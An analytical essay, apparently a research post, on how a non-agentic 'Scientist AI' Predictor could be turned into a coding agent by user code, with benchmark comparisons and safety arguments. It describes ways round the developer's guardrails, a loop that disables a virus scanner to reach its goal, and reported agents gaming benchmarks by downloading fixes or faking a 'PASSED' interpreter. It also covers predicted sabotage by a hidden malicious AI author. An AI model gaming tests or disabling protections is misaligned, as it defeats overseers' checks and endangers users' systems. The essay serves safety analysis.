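Bengio and colleagues assume only that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries it receives in deployment, except for a share that shrinks with training. They warn that after any finite amount of training, it may be overconfident on some rare queries. Claim 4.9 is explicitly about a Predictor that approximates its target well, but a particular Predictor might not do so for questions about half a vocabulary.

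There is some evidence that the form of the question matters. Gzip stores repeated strings in a dictionary and compresses a whole repeated string very efficiently. Delétang and colleagues explain that extending a text one byte at a time can miss such a string, which biases the samples. Chinchilla doesn't have this problem, because it was trained to predict one step ahead. The Predictor is trained to judge statements, so in this respect it could be closer to gzip.

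The way a user divides the vocabulary may matter too. Any division gives the same result if the probabilities are exact, but networks estimate them less accurately for some groupings than for others. Mnih and Hinton (2008), in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, report that Morin and Bengio's tree made their model about a hundred times faster but considerably less accurate than the ordinary version, even though the tree was built using expert knowledge. Mnih and Hinton built their own word trees from data. A user of the Predictor could likewise try several divisions and keep whichever gave the best scripts.

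Errors can also compound. If an unlucky draw makes the script import the wrong library, that line becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the Predictor will accurately estimate how a programmer who had written that line would continue. Delétang and colleagues note that small errors often accumulate this way when a model extends its own output, and that good compression doesn't strictly guarantee good samples. They add that in practice, better prediction has usually come with better generation.

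The procedure could still work with a limit on query length. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor for queries of bounded length, and each query has to contain the script so far. A script of five hundred tokens should fit easily within any useful limit. For a large program, a user could work on one function at a time and include only a short description of the others, as programmers do with code too long to remember. This would lose some accuracy wherever the description left out something important.

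A developer could also have the Predictor refuse such questions. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of Scientist AI should not answer questions about agents' behavior, which would rule out "what would this programmer write next?" But a user can ask about a program without mentioning a programmer. For example, the user could take the shortest Python programs that pass a given set of tests, pick the first in alphabetical order, and ask how likely it is that its first token is `import`. The answer is a mathematical fact, but the Predictor would rarely have enough computing power to work it out. It would have to spread its probability over plausible candidates, and a program drawn from these might well pass the tests.

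No real Predictor exists yet, so nobody has tried any of this on one. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on LawZero's objective and sorted data to compare the two approaches, although they don't intend to build the Predictor that way. This hybrid may provide an early opportunity to test the halving procedure. It would start out with a language model's knowledge of what token comes next, so if the procedure failed even there, that would be a good reason to doubt that Claim 4.9 matters much in practice.

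My example of 50 milliseconds per answer may be optimistic as well.

### The shorter route through the Explainer

The Predictor can return the network's estimate directly, which is fast, or it can have the Explainer propose several sets of relevant statements, judge each set and average the results. If the second method took five seconds per answer, the 8,500 queries would take almost twelve hours. But the second method already produces text, and a user who can see that text doesn't need the halving procedure.

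The design has included a generator from the start. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues pairs a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that answers questions. In the 2026 version, the Explainer generates statements, which can include code. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that the system needs a generator because an estimator that provides only probabilities can't come up with hypotheses or construct an argument.

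A user could submit the query "There is a Python script of under 500 tokens that puts the date into each photo's file name and overwrites nothing." The most convincing argument for this claim is an actual script, so a good Explainer would tend to write one, and the Predictor would then estimate how likely that script is to work. If the developer shows users the explanation along with the probability, the user gets both the finished script and the estimate from a single query.

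The same would happen with many other requests. A user who wants a faster sorting routine can ask whether one exists, and a user with a broken script can ask whether changing one line would fix it. In each case a good explanation contains the code. The developer could remove code from explanations before releasing them, but any ordinary language model could still write the script from a sufficiently detailed description in plain English.

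The Predictor's check on the Explainer is meant to make misleading arguments harmless, but it is less reassuring when the argument is a program. A user can copy a script from an explanation and run it regardless of the probability the Predictor assigns, so the developer would need the guardrail to evaluate the explanation as well as the probability.

Keeping the Explainer's text internal closes this route but limits people's ability to inspect the system's reasoning, which is why Bengio and colleagues want the statements to be available. A developer could show the text to auditors and withhold it from customers. Customers would then again need 8,500 questions to recover a fifty-line script. This is slow, since a free chatbot can write the same script in seconds, but a program can ask the questions unattended.

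## Building a coding agent around probability answers

A chatbot can write fifty versions of a script in a few minutes, and the Predictor can estimate how likely each one is to work. A user with access to a chatbot therefore doesn't need to recover the script from the Predictor token by token. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, as LawZero intends. A few more lines of the user's own code turn this arrangement into a coding agent.

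### Judging programs that another model wrote

In the simplest design, a language model proposes programs, and the user's code sends each one to the Predictor with a statement such as "This script adds the date to every photo's name without overwriting any photos." The user then runs a program whose statement received a high probability.

Suppose the task is hard and only 5% of the proposed programs work. The chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but a user who can't tell which ones work and picks at random still gets a working program only 5% of the time. Now suppose the user accepts every program that scores above some threshold, and that 90% of working programs and 2% of faulty ones do. Out of 1,000 programs, the user would accept 45 of the 50 that work and 19 of the 950 that are faulty, so about 70% of the accepted programs (45 of 64) would work.

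Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a working program when the user picks at random among the accepted ones:

S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here N is the number of proposals, a is the chance that a proposal both works and passes (0.045 in the example), and s is the chance that it passes at all (0.064). The first factor is the 70% chance that a passing proposal works. The second is the chance that at least one proposal passes, which is 96% with 50 proposals, so the user succeeds about 68% of the time. Another thousand proposals would bring the second factor close to 1 but leave the first unchanged. To get past 70%, the user needs better proposals or a judge that passes fewer faulty ones.

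Both the 92% and the 2% are optimistic. The 92% is calculated as if every task were equally hard, but real models repeatedly fail on the same tasks, which often leaves even a perfect judge with no correct program to select. In Iyengar's data, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

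*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports on a judge of software repairs that accepted 12.6% of the incorrect ones, compared with the 2% in the example. That judge's training included reinforcement learning, which LawZero rules out for the Predictor. A version trained without it accepted 27% of incorrect repairs. If the example used 12.6% instead of 2%, only 27% of the accepted programs would work, which is still five times the rate from picking at random.

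Having other models check an answer helps less than one might expect. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Giving the Predictor the same query twice would help even less, because the network is a fixed function and would return the same direct estimate.

LawZero wants the Predictor's answers to be calibrated for the sake of honesty, but calibration would also make it a convenient part for judging programs in somebody else's agent. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), some judges score each program separately and others compare programs in pairs. Separate scoring takes little compute and is easy to run in parallel, but the judge has to be calibrated on an absolute scale. *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns judges that score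 software fixes without running them, likewise argues that calibration and accuracy matter as much as how often the judge's top choice is right.

The closest existing experiment appears in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each report, a model must write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and hidden tests check whether the patch works. Three models each wrote one patch per report, and a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the judge and chose one of the three patches. The three models solved 76.1% of the problems on average, and the best of them solved 76.8%. The judge's choices solved 78.2%, while a perfect judge's would have solved 84.4%. The judge therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the three models' average and a perfect judge's score.

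That is a modest gain, though the judge was probably a much weaker programmer than the models it judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model of the judge's generation, solves only 54.4% of the tasks on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026). It seems a judge can improve on proposals it could not have written itself. Writing patches and choosing among them can also be cleanly separated. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, write eight patches per task, then tried one selection method after another on the same stored patches.

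### Choosing one action at a time

Judging whole programs works badly when a task needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps and a proposer gets each one right half the time. A complete proposal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so 50 complete proposals have less than a 5% chance of including a correct one. If the user instead collects five proposals for each step and keeps the best before moving to the next, then with a perfect judge, the chance of finding a correct option at every step is (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 73%. The proposer writes only as much as it would for five complete programs.

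The second design is built on this idea. At each step, the user's program lists the actions it could take. It then queries the Predictor for the probability of reaching the goal after each one and takes the action with the highest number:

next action = the a that maximises Q(goal | situation so far, do(a)).

For the holiday photos, the goal might be "By noon every photo has its date in its name and none is missing." The Predictor might return 0.94 for copying the folder to a backup disk first, 0.88 for running the renaming script at once, and 0.35 for deleting apparent duplicates. The program makes the backup, although it contains no plan and no rule about backups. Each number reflects the rest of the job because the Predictor has to forecast how the job will end.

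The "do" matters because people's actions are also evidence about their situation. People who run file-recovery software have usually just lost files, so learning that someone ran it should raise the estimated chance that photos are missing, although running it doesn't make any disappear. A program choosing an action needs to know what the action would cause. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer such questions about the effects of its own released answers, and suggest generating practice statements in "do" form during training. A Predictor that learned this well could probably also answer questions about "do(run script 7)".

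Their guardrail depends on the same skill, since it has to predict the harm an action would cause. A user can ask about a goal instead of a harm and look for high probabilities instead of low ones. The user could even keep asking about harm by defining the harm as "a photo still has its old name at noon" and taking the action that makes it least likely. A developer would find it hard to remove the ability to choose actions without also damaging the guardrail.

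A short argument suggests that looking only one step ahead can work even for a long task. Suppose the context states that a competent programmer will take over after the next action, and that she would succeed 60% of the time from the present situation. That 60% is a weighted average over the actions she might take next, so at least one of them must give a 60% chance or better. The user's program takes the best one and then, instead of handing over, repeats the query. On average its chance of success never falls below 60%, and it rises whenever the best action is better than the one she would usually have taken. If the estimates are exact and the list of actions includes her options, the program does at least as well as the programmer. Real estimates are inexact, however, and always taking the highest one tends to select actions that the Predictor has overrated.

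The procedure takes little time. Choosing among 50 actions at each of 40 steps takes 50 × 40 = 2,000 estimates, although there are 50⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁸, possible sequences. At 50 milliseconds each, the estimates take 100 seconds, less than a quarter of the time needed to recover one fifty-line script by halving the vocabulary. The 50 queries within a step don't depend on each other, so a program that sent them together would wait about two seconds over all 40 steps. If every answer required the slower method with the Explainer, at five seconds each, that program would wait a little over three minutes.

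### Running the code and asking again

The third design combines the other two and also runs the code. A language model suggests scripts, the Predictor scores them, and the user's program runs the best-scoring one and includes the script's output in the next query.

```
goal   = "By noon every photo has its date in its name
          and none is missing"                        # GOAL
record = "The folder holds 400 photos."               # MEMORY

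repeat up to 40 times:
    scripts = 50 suggestions from a language model
    for each script:
        score = Predictor(x: record + do(run script), y: goal)
    best   = the script with the highest score
    output = run(best)                                # POWER TO ACT
    record = record + best + output                   # MEMORY
    if Predictor(x: record, y: goal) > 0.99: stop
```

The Predictor appears in two places and returns a number in both. The goal is one sentence, and changing it to "By noon every photo is on a public website" produces a different agent without any change to the Predictor. The memory is text that grows with each round. Only the line containing `run` lets the program act. Without that line, the program is a forecasting tool that prints the highest-rated script and stops.

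Running the script lets the loop recover from mistakes. If the first script fails on two photos with the same date, the error message goes into the record. In the next round, the Predictor should give that script a very low score and give a high score to a version that adds a number to each name. Program output counts as fact under LawZero's sorting rule, so the loop collects the most trustworthy kind of evidence.

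This process doesn't retrain the Predictor, so the Predictor's training still meets the conditions of the safety theorem. Consequence-invariant training removes the influence of consequences from the network, but consequences still influence the system through the `record` variable. The system as a whole tries things, observes the results and changes its behaviour to get closer to a goal.

### How little code a working agent needs

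Some of the best-performing coding agents are not much longer than a dozen lines of pseudocode. The clearest example is mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team announced in July 2025. It consisted of 100 lines of Python and solved 65% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The program gives a language model a task description and one tool, the command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the output goes back to the model for the next command. Liu and Han (2026) explain in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the program doesn't shorten the conversation when it grows too long. If the history no longer fits into the model's input, the attempt ends.

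By September 2026, Vals AI had measured a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent and had stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had saturated. mini-SWE-agent was still a minimal program with a single tool, so better models probably account for most of the 32-point rise. GLM 5.3 Flash solved 92.0% of the tasks at about two cents per task.

Commercial coding products surround the model with a much larger program, usually called a harness. It adds long instructions, special tools for searching and editing files, and automatic summaries of long conversations. Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two such products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. With the four models they ran on the larger of their two sets of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Switching harnesses changed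 the outcome of about 13% of the hardest tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed about the same share.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with three other harnesses on 58 chains of coding requests, across four models. Mini-SWE-agent did clearly better in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly worse in none.

| Model and tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Larger harness | Source |
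|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 SWE-bench tasks | 93.1% | 95.1% (Claude Code) | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 500 SWE-bench tasks | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) | Vals AI |
| GPT 5.5, 500 SWE-bench tasks | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 58 chains of requests | 67% | 53% (Codex CLI) | *BOBA* |

Some of these gaps in single rows could be due to chance, since Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They also found a few pairings of model and harness where the harness made a real difference. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another. But no harness was consistently best, and a user who writes a hundred-line harness does not seem to lose much.

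Results were similar on a harder benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of 642 longer tasks through mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the top score, 99.4%. Because the models differ, the gap is weak evidence about the harness's effect. In a separate comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, they found that changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy.

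### Search guided by an evaluator

In mini-SWE-agent, a single model both proposes and chooses. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve separates the two jobs, so it more closely resembles the loop above. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, describes the system as pairing Gemini language models with automated evaluators.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaEvolve works. A user supplies an evaluator, ordinary code that runs a program and scores it. The system keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the highest scorers become the basis for the next round. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

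The goal, memory and power to act are in much the same places as in the pseudocode. The user's scoring code contains the goal, the stored population is the memory, and the evaluator runs the programs. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used the system, points out that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever its scoring code measures. The system can keep finding better solutions even if the language model doesn't have that goal itself.

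The proposer can be fairly weak if the evaluator is reliable. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the best published result was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. But on a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

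FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that its developers described in *Nature* in January 2024, worked on the same principle with much less capable models. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model, but it found new solutions to the cap set problem, a well-known question in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve handles files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that algorithms it optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. In July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve by providing a starting algorithm and a goal.

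None of these experiments tests a Scientist AI. The models in mini-SWE-agent write their own commands, and companies generally train such models to use tools. AlphaEvolve's evaluator runs each program and measures the result, whereas the Predictor would have to estimate the result before the program runs. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* is an ordinary language model and chose among patches from agents that had already worked in the software project. These systems show that the code around a model can be very short and that proposing and judging can be separate jobs, but how well the Predictor would judge is still unknown.

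If the Predictor judged well, it could make evaluator-guided search usable where AlphaEvolve can't be used. AlphaEvolve can throw away thousands of failed programs because a bad mathematical construction harms nobody, but a user can't try fifty ways of reorganising a company's only customer database and keep the best. With the Predictor, the user could score all fifty before running any of them. Agents would then cause fewer accidents, which would make them safer when careful people use them. They could also act in places where trial and error is now too harmful or too easy to notice.

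### Agency in audited code

In Remark 3.40 of their paper on the Predictor's honesty, Bengio and colleagues at LawZero accept that a Scaffold that calls both an untrusted agent and a guardrail may be agentic as a whole. A coding loop fits that description, except that its author can leave out the guardrail.

Appendix C.1 addresses the objection that a competitive AI has to be active. Critics might say that it would need to run experiments, search databases and execute code, and that developers usually build these abilities with loops that resemble planning. Bengio and colleagues answer that agency can be placed in "explicit, audited Scaffold code" or left to people, so that the system's goals are visible and not hidden in a network's weights.

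The paper allows the system to use a tool only to make its answer to the current query more accurate. The result may enter the Predictor only as context, and must not train it to steer the world through its tool calls. New documents must first be sorted into facts and communication acts. If a learned component chooses the tool calls, its success should be measured by how much it improves the approximation of the posterior, not by its effect on the world. The design of a full agent is outside the paper's scope.

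There are good arguments for this position. An engineer can read the pseudocode above in a minute, find the goal, and delete the line that runs scripts, which nobody can do with the billions of weights in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. It would also be easy to add a step where a person approves each script before it runs. And if the loop does something terrible, investigators can look up who wrote the goal.

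An auditor can read the loop's goal but cannot tell from it how the loop will pursue that goal. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems tend to seek power and preserve themselves, because doing so is useful for almost any final goal. An honest Predictor's estimates would accurately reflect that usefulness. Suppose a virus scanner keeps interrupting the renaming script. The Predictor might return a 0.90 probability of success for waiting and 0.96 for switching the scanner off, and both figures might be right. The loop would then switch off the scanner, although its goal mentions only photos and the Predictor has no preference. An auditor would therefore have to examine the loop's actions as well as its goal.

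When Liu and Han let their agents use the web in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts instead of working one out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". They now grade each patch on a fresh copy of the system. These researchers were looking for cheating and controlled the machines, but someone running a loop at home might not check for it.

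More fundamentally, the word "audited" applies only to the developer's code. LawZero can audit its own Scaffold and require its business customers to do the same. But a coding loop belongs to the user, who can write it in an afternoon, run it on a private computer and leave out the approval step. The conditions in Appendix C.1 don't bind that user either. The photo loop breaks the first condition because it runs scripts to change the folder, not to improve an estimate.

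Such a user doesn't need the Predictor for ordinary tasks, since a cheap language model in a hundred lines of Python already makes a capable agent. If a proposer succeeds 92% of the time, a judge that passes 90% of good programs and 12.6% of bad ones raises the success rate to about 99%, which is convenient but changes little about what the user can do. On a task where the proposer succeeds 5% of the time, the same judge raises the rate to 27%, and the better judge from the first example raises it to 70%. The Predictor would therefore add most on difficult tasks that freely available models usually fail, which may include those a developer worries about most.

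The developer would see very little of this, because the 2,000 queries in a forty-step job would arrive as separate questions about files, scripts and the state of a folder at noon.

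## How far code chosen by probability can be trusted

A correct probability about a program does not make the program safe. The photo loop in the previous section would switch off the virus scanner based on an accurate estimate. How far a user can trust the code depends on the query and on how the user's program selected among the answers.

### Asking about an author or about a program

LawZero divides records into communication acts and facts, so users can ask about code in two ways. They can ask what somebody wrote, as in "The next word this programmer typed was `rename`," or they can ask about the program itself, as in "This script renames all 400 photos without an error."

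Code drawn from predictions of what a programmer would write reproduces that programmer's mistakes. Suppose 30% of people who write photo-renaming scripts forget that two photos can have the same date. An accurate Predictor gives the version with this bug a probability of 30%, so a program that draws tokens from its estimates writes the bug about 30% of the time. More training brings the figure closer to 30%, not to zero. The code also reproduces the programmer's aims, so if the context describes a contractor who leaves backdoors in clients' software, the drawn code will contain backdoors about as often as the contractor's does. An unlucky draw can have a similar effect. After a line that sends file names to an unknown address, the most likely author is someone who writes such code on purpose, and the Predictor estimates the next lines accordingly.

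Asking whether a program will pass a test doesn't involve its author, but code chosen this way is fitted to the test. If the test folder holds three photos, a script that lists only those three file names will pass but do nothing for the other 397 photos. The fake Python interpreter that printed "PASSED" in the earlier benchmark experiment is an extreme case. A user can write a better test, but security is hard to test because a flaw often appears only on an input that nobody tried.

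The Predictor can also estimate the probability of broader statements, such as "No input makes this script delete a file." Bengio and colleagues want its answers to be less certain when a statement is ambiguous, so a vague claim like "this script is secure" should rarely get a probability close to 1. A user who wants a confident answer therefore has to specify exactly what the script must not do.

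### Conditioning on success

A user can also combine the two and ask what a programmer did, given that it worked. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(action | success) = P(success | action) × P(action) / P(success).

The denominator is the same for every action, so each action's probability is proportional to how well it works times how often programmers take it. The query still predicts what a person will do, but it now favours actions for their results, as a planner would.

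The effect is small for an easy goal and large for a hard one. In this invented example, the easy goal is to rename the photos by noon, and the hard goal is to rename them in under two seconds while a virus scanner inspects every file.

| Action | How often programmers take it | Chance of success, easy goal | Probability given success | Chance of success, hard goal | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
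| Run a simple script | 90% | 60% | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Run a carefully tuned script | 9% | 95% | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Switch off the scanner, then run a script | 1% | 99% | 2% | 90% | 83% |

Conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 / P(success). For the easy goal, programmers succeed 64% of the time overall, so no action can become more than 1.6 times as likely. For the hard goal, they succeed about 1% of the time, so the limit is 93 times. The same limit applies to harm. If one ordinary script in 10,000 does serious damage, conditioning on a goal that people reach half the time can raise this to at most one in 5,000, while conditioning on a goal they reach once in a thousand tries could raise it to one in ten.

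The coding loop from the previous section has no such limit, because it ignores how often people take an action. Even for the easy goal, it would switch off the scanner every time, because 99% is more than 95%.

Conditioning can also produce bad plans. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes two ways predicted actions can differ from the best ones. One is auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model learns from people who acted on information the model doesn't have, and then treats its own actions as evidence of that information. For example, people who delete their original photos have usually checked that copies exist. If a user's program draws the action "delete the originals" and records it as a programmer's choice, the Predictor should raise its probability that copies exist, although nobody has checked. Writing the action in "do" form prevents this, because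 an imposed action is not evidence about copies.

The other problem, predictor-policy incoherence, can arise when the data contain a few experts and many novices. An expert might take a database offline, repair it and bring it back, while most people who take one offline make things worse. The Predictor would correctly give a lower probability of success after the database is taken offline, so the user's program would avoid the step an expert would take. The "do" form doesn't help, since the estimate is still based on an average person taking the remaining steps. The user would have to state in the context that an expert will take them.

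### LawZero's concession about plans

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues concede that if someone asks a Scientist AI for action plans, the risks of instrumental goals (things useful for almost any purpose, such as access or money) "could re-emerge, even without a formal reward function". They worry that picking high-probability plans could resemble maximising a reward, and that a goal which is hard to reach within the safety rules could lead to a plan that exploits a loophole. Switching off the scanner would be such a loophole if the rules forbade only losing photos.

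One of their remedies is to ask counterfactual questions, in which the Predictor assumes that its answer will have no effect, perhaps because the system deletes it immediately. This is effective against self-fulfilling predictions but does little about a dangerous plan, because the script still switches off the scanner if somebody runs it.

Another remedy is the guardrail, a second instance of the Scientist AI. It does address the plan's content, as long as the definition of harm covers an unprotected computer and the second instance doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

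The proposal is to reject contradictory queries and also those whose premise is extremely improbable, especially if harm could result. Bayes' rule supports this, because refusing to condition on any success rarer than one in 100 would prevent conditioning from multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 100. But almost any detailed premise is improbable, including harmless ones such as an exact description of one person's 400 photos. A developer would therefore have to measure how surprising the success is given everything else in the context.

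This rule would also miss the coding loop, because the loop's premise contains only an ordinary situation and an action to impose, and the goal is in the statement to be judged. Only a check on harm would have a chance of stopping the loop.

### Predicting what a dangerous AI would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model that accurately predicts observations, such as the text of a web page, can be dangerous to use even if it has no goals of its own. Asking it to predict another AI is "highly unsafe", because that AI may be unsafe. Similarly, a person doing their best to mimic a malicious superintelligence would not be trustworthy. The paper recommends using the model to predict useful work by humans instead.

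Hubinger and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to show how much context affects a model's output. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote a text that claimed to be a full solution. They note that this shows only that the model predicted a document claiming to solve the problem.

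The same problem arises with code. Adding "the author says this script passed all its tests" to the context makes code by authors who say such things more probable, including some who weakened the tests. LawZero's design has an advantage here because it lets a user state as fact, rather than as the author's claim, that the script passed.

A more serious problem arises when the condition is very unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a full solution to alignment would be so surprising today that a model might infer a strange cause, such as a malicious superintelligence that had fooled everyone. In programming, the context might describe a flawless 50,000-line file system that one person posted after an afternoon's work. A person couldn't write that much code in an afternoon, so an AI probably wrote it, and the user would get the code such an AI would write, including any sabotage.

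In 2023, the worry that a model would predict code written by an AI applied mainly to predictions about the future, and Hubinger and colleagues considered asking only about alternative versions of the present. That offers less protection now that coding agents solve nearly every problem in SWE-bench Verified, because an AI could plausibly have written present-day code too. A user could specify that the code was written in 2015, which would make a human author almost certain, but would then get only code that people could plausibly have written in 2015.

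LawZero's papers contain a partial reply. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the prior favours short theories, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden agentic instructions starts out 1,024 times less probable. They also expect such a theory to predict the data less well. But a strong enough condition can outweigh this penalty. If a flawless program is a million times more likely with the hidden agent than without it, conditioning on a flawless program moves the odds from about 1,000 to 1 against the agent to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Attributing the program to an ordinary AI requires no such theory, because the data already show that AI agents write code.

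Bengio and colleagues (2026) count it as an error if the Predictor gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the exact posterior does. But if the user's condition does make a malicious author likely, the exact posterior also assigns that a high probability, and an accurate Predictor should predict malicious code.

An accurate copy of a human programmer is arguably no more dangerous than the programmer. This argument is convincing for ordinary requests, where conditioning on success changes little, but less so as the required success gets rarer. Asking about the program itself, such as whether a script sends data elsewhere, is safer because the answer doesn't depend on who wrote it.

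### Why the best score is too high

Even when the question about the program is well chosen, the highest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose a user has 100 scripts, each with a true 50% chance of working, and the Predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimates average about 50%, which is correct. But the largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so the top script gets an estimate of about 75% while its true chance of working is still 50%. With 10,000 scripts, the top estimate would be about 88%, with the same true chance.

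Usually some scripts really are better than others. If their true chances of working also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 100 scores is about 85%, and the script that gets it works about 68% of the time. Choosing by score then helps, but only half of the apparent advantage is real.

A Predictor's top score in a batch of similar scripts can be far too high because of errors in the trained network. The exact posterior would not have this problem, because it already takes account of all the evidence about each script. The problem can occur even if the Predictor is well calibrated over all queries, so that three quarters of the statements to which it gives 75%, on weather, medicine and software, are true.

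Bengio and colleagues call their accuracy guarantee "distributional" because it allows overconfident answers to rare queries, and a search for high scores tends to find those answers. If the Predictor badly overrates one script in 10,000, the forty-step job from the previous section, with its 2,000 estimates, has an 18% chance of including at least one such script. If an overrated script is always chosen in its round, about one in 200 of the scripts that run will be overrated. Those scripts can do damage even if the guarantee holds for the queries that users ask.

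In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed putting a confidence interval around each estimate and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. In a search, the margin also has to grow with the number of candidates. In the example where all scripts are equally good, it would be 25 points for 100 scripts and 38 for 10,000. A developer who sees each query separately may not know how many candidates there were.

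### Whether current models' probabilities add up

Nobody can measure the Predictor's errors yet, but researchers can test language models on similar questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which says that an overall probability must equal the weighted average over the possible cases:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, including a newspaper that may be careful or careless. On the evidence given, the probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked the models for each of these numbers in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another, and compared the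 direct answer for the overall probability with the weighted average. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, which also covered faulty pumps, battery tests and chains of linked claims.

The results are in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap between the two answers | Gap that persists across rewordings | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
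| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to find out whether the gaps were noise. The gaps clearly persisted for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, so asking again and averaging would not remove them. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the gaps mostly differed from question to question.

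The gaps were almost zero on simple items that stated every number. They were largest on chains of linked claims described in words, where they reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Questions about software are probably more like the linked claims, because whether a script works often depends on several conditions that nobody has quantified.

A small part of the test used "do" questions, which ask how likely an outcome is if someone intervenes. A coding loop relies on questions of this kind. The models' answers agreed with their own calculations in 68 of 70 checks. In one of the two failures, DeepSeek gave 0.67 as the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging. The right answer was 0.605, and 0.67 was the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. A coding loop that made this mistake could copy a habit of successful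 programmers that doesn't contribute to their success.

Coherent answers can still be wrong. A Predictor that returned 0.5 for every query would satisfy the law of total probability. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08, but its average error was 0.34, or about eight percentage points near 50%. Part of that error comes from how the model interpreted words like "usually". Still, a standard deviation of 10 points would produce errors of roughly that size, so the example with 100 scripts is plausible.

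The gap is a useful warning because a user can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Within each model, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of coherent ones. A user could ask how likely a script is to work, then ask again separately for the case where some photos share a date and the case where none do, and hold the script back if the combined result doesn't match the first answer.

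When they disagree, the case-by-case answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. This is a reason for caution about LawZero's slower method, which averages over cases that the Explainer proposes. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that drew out more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

### Calibration on code

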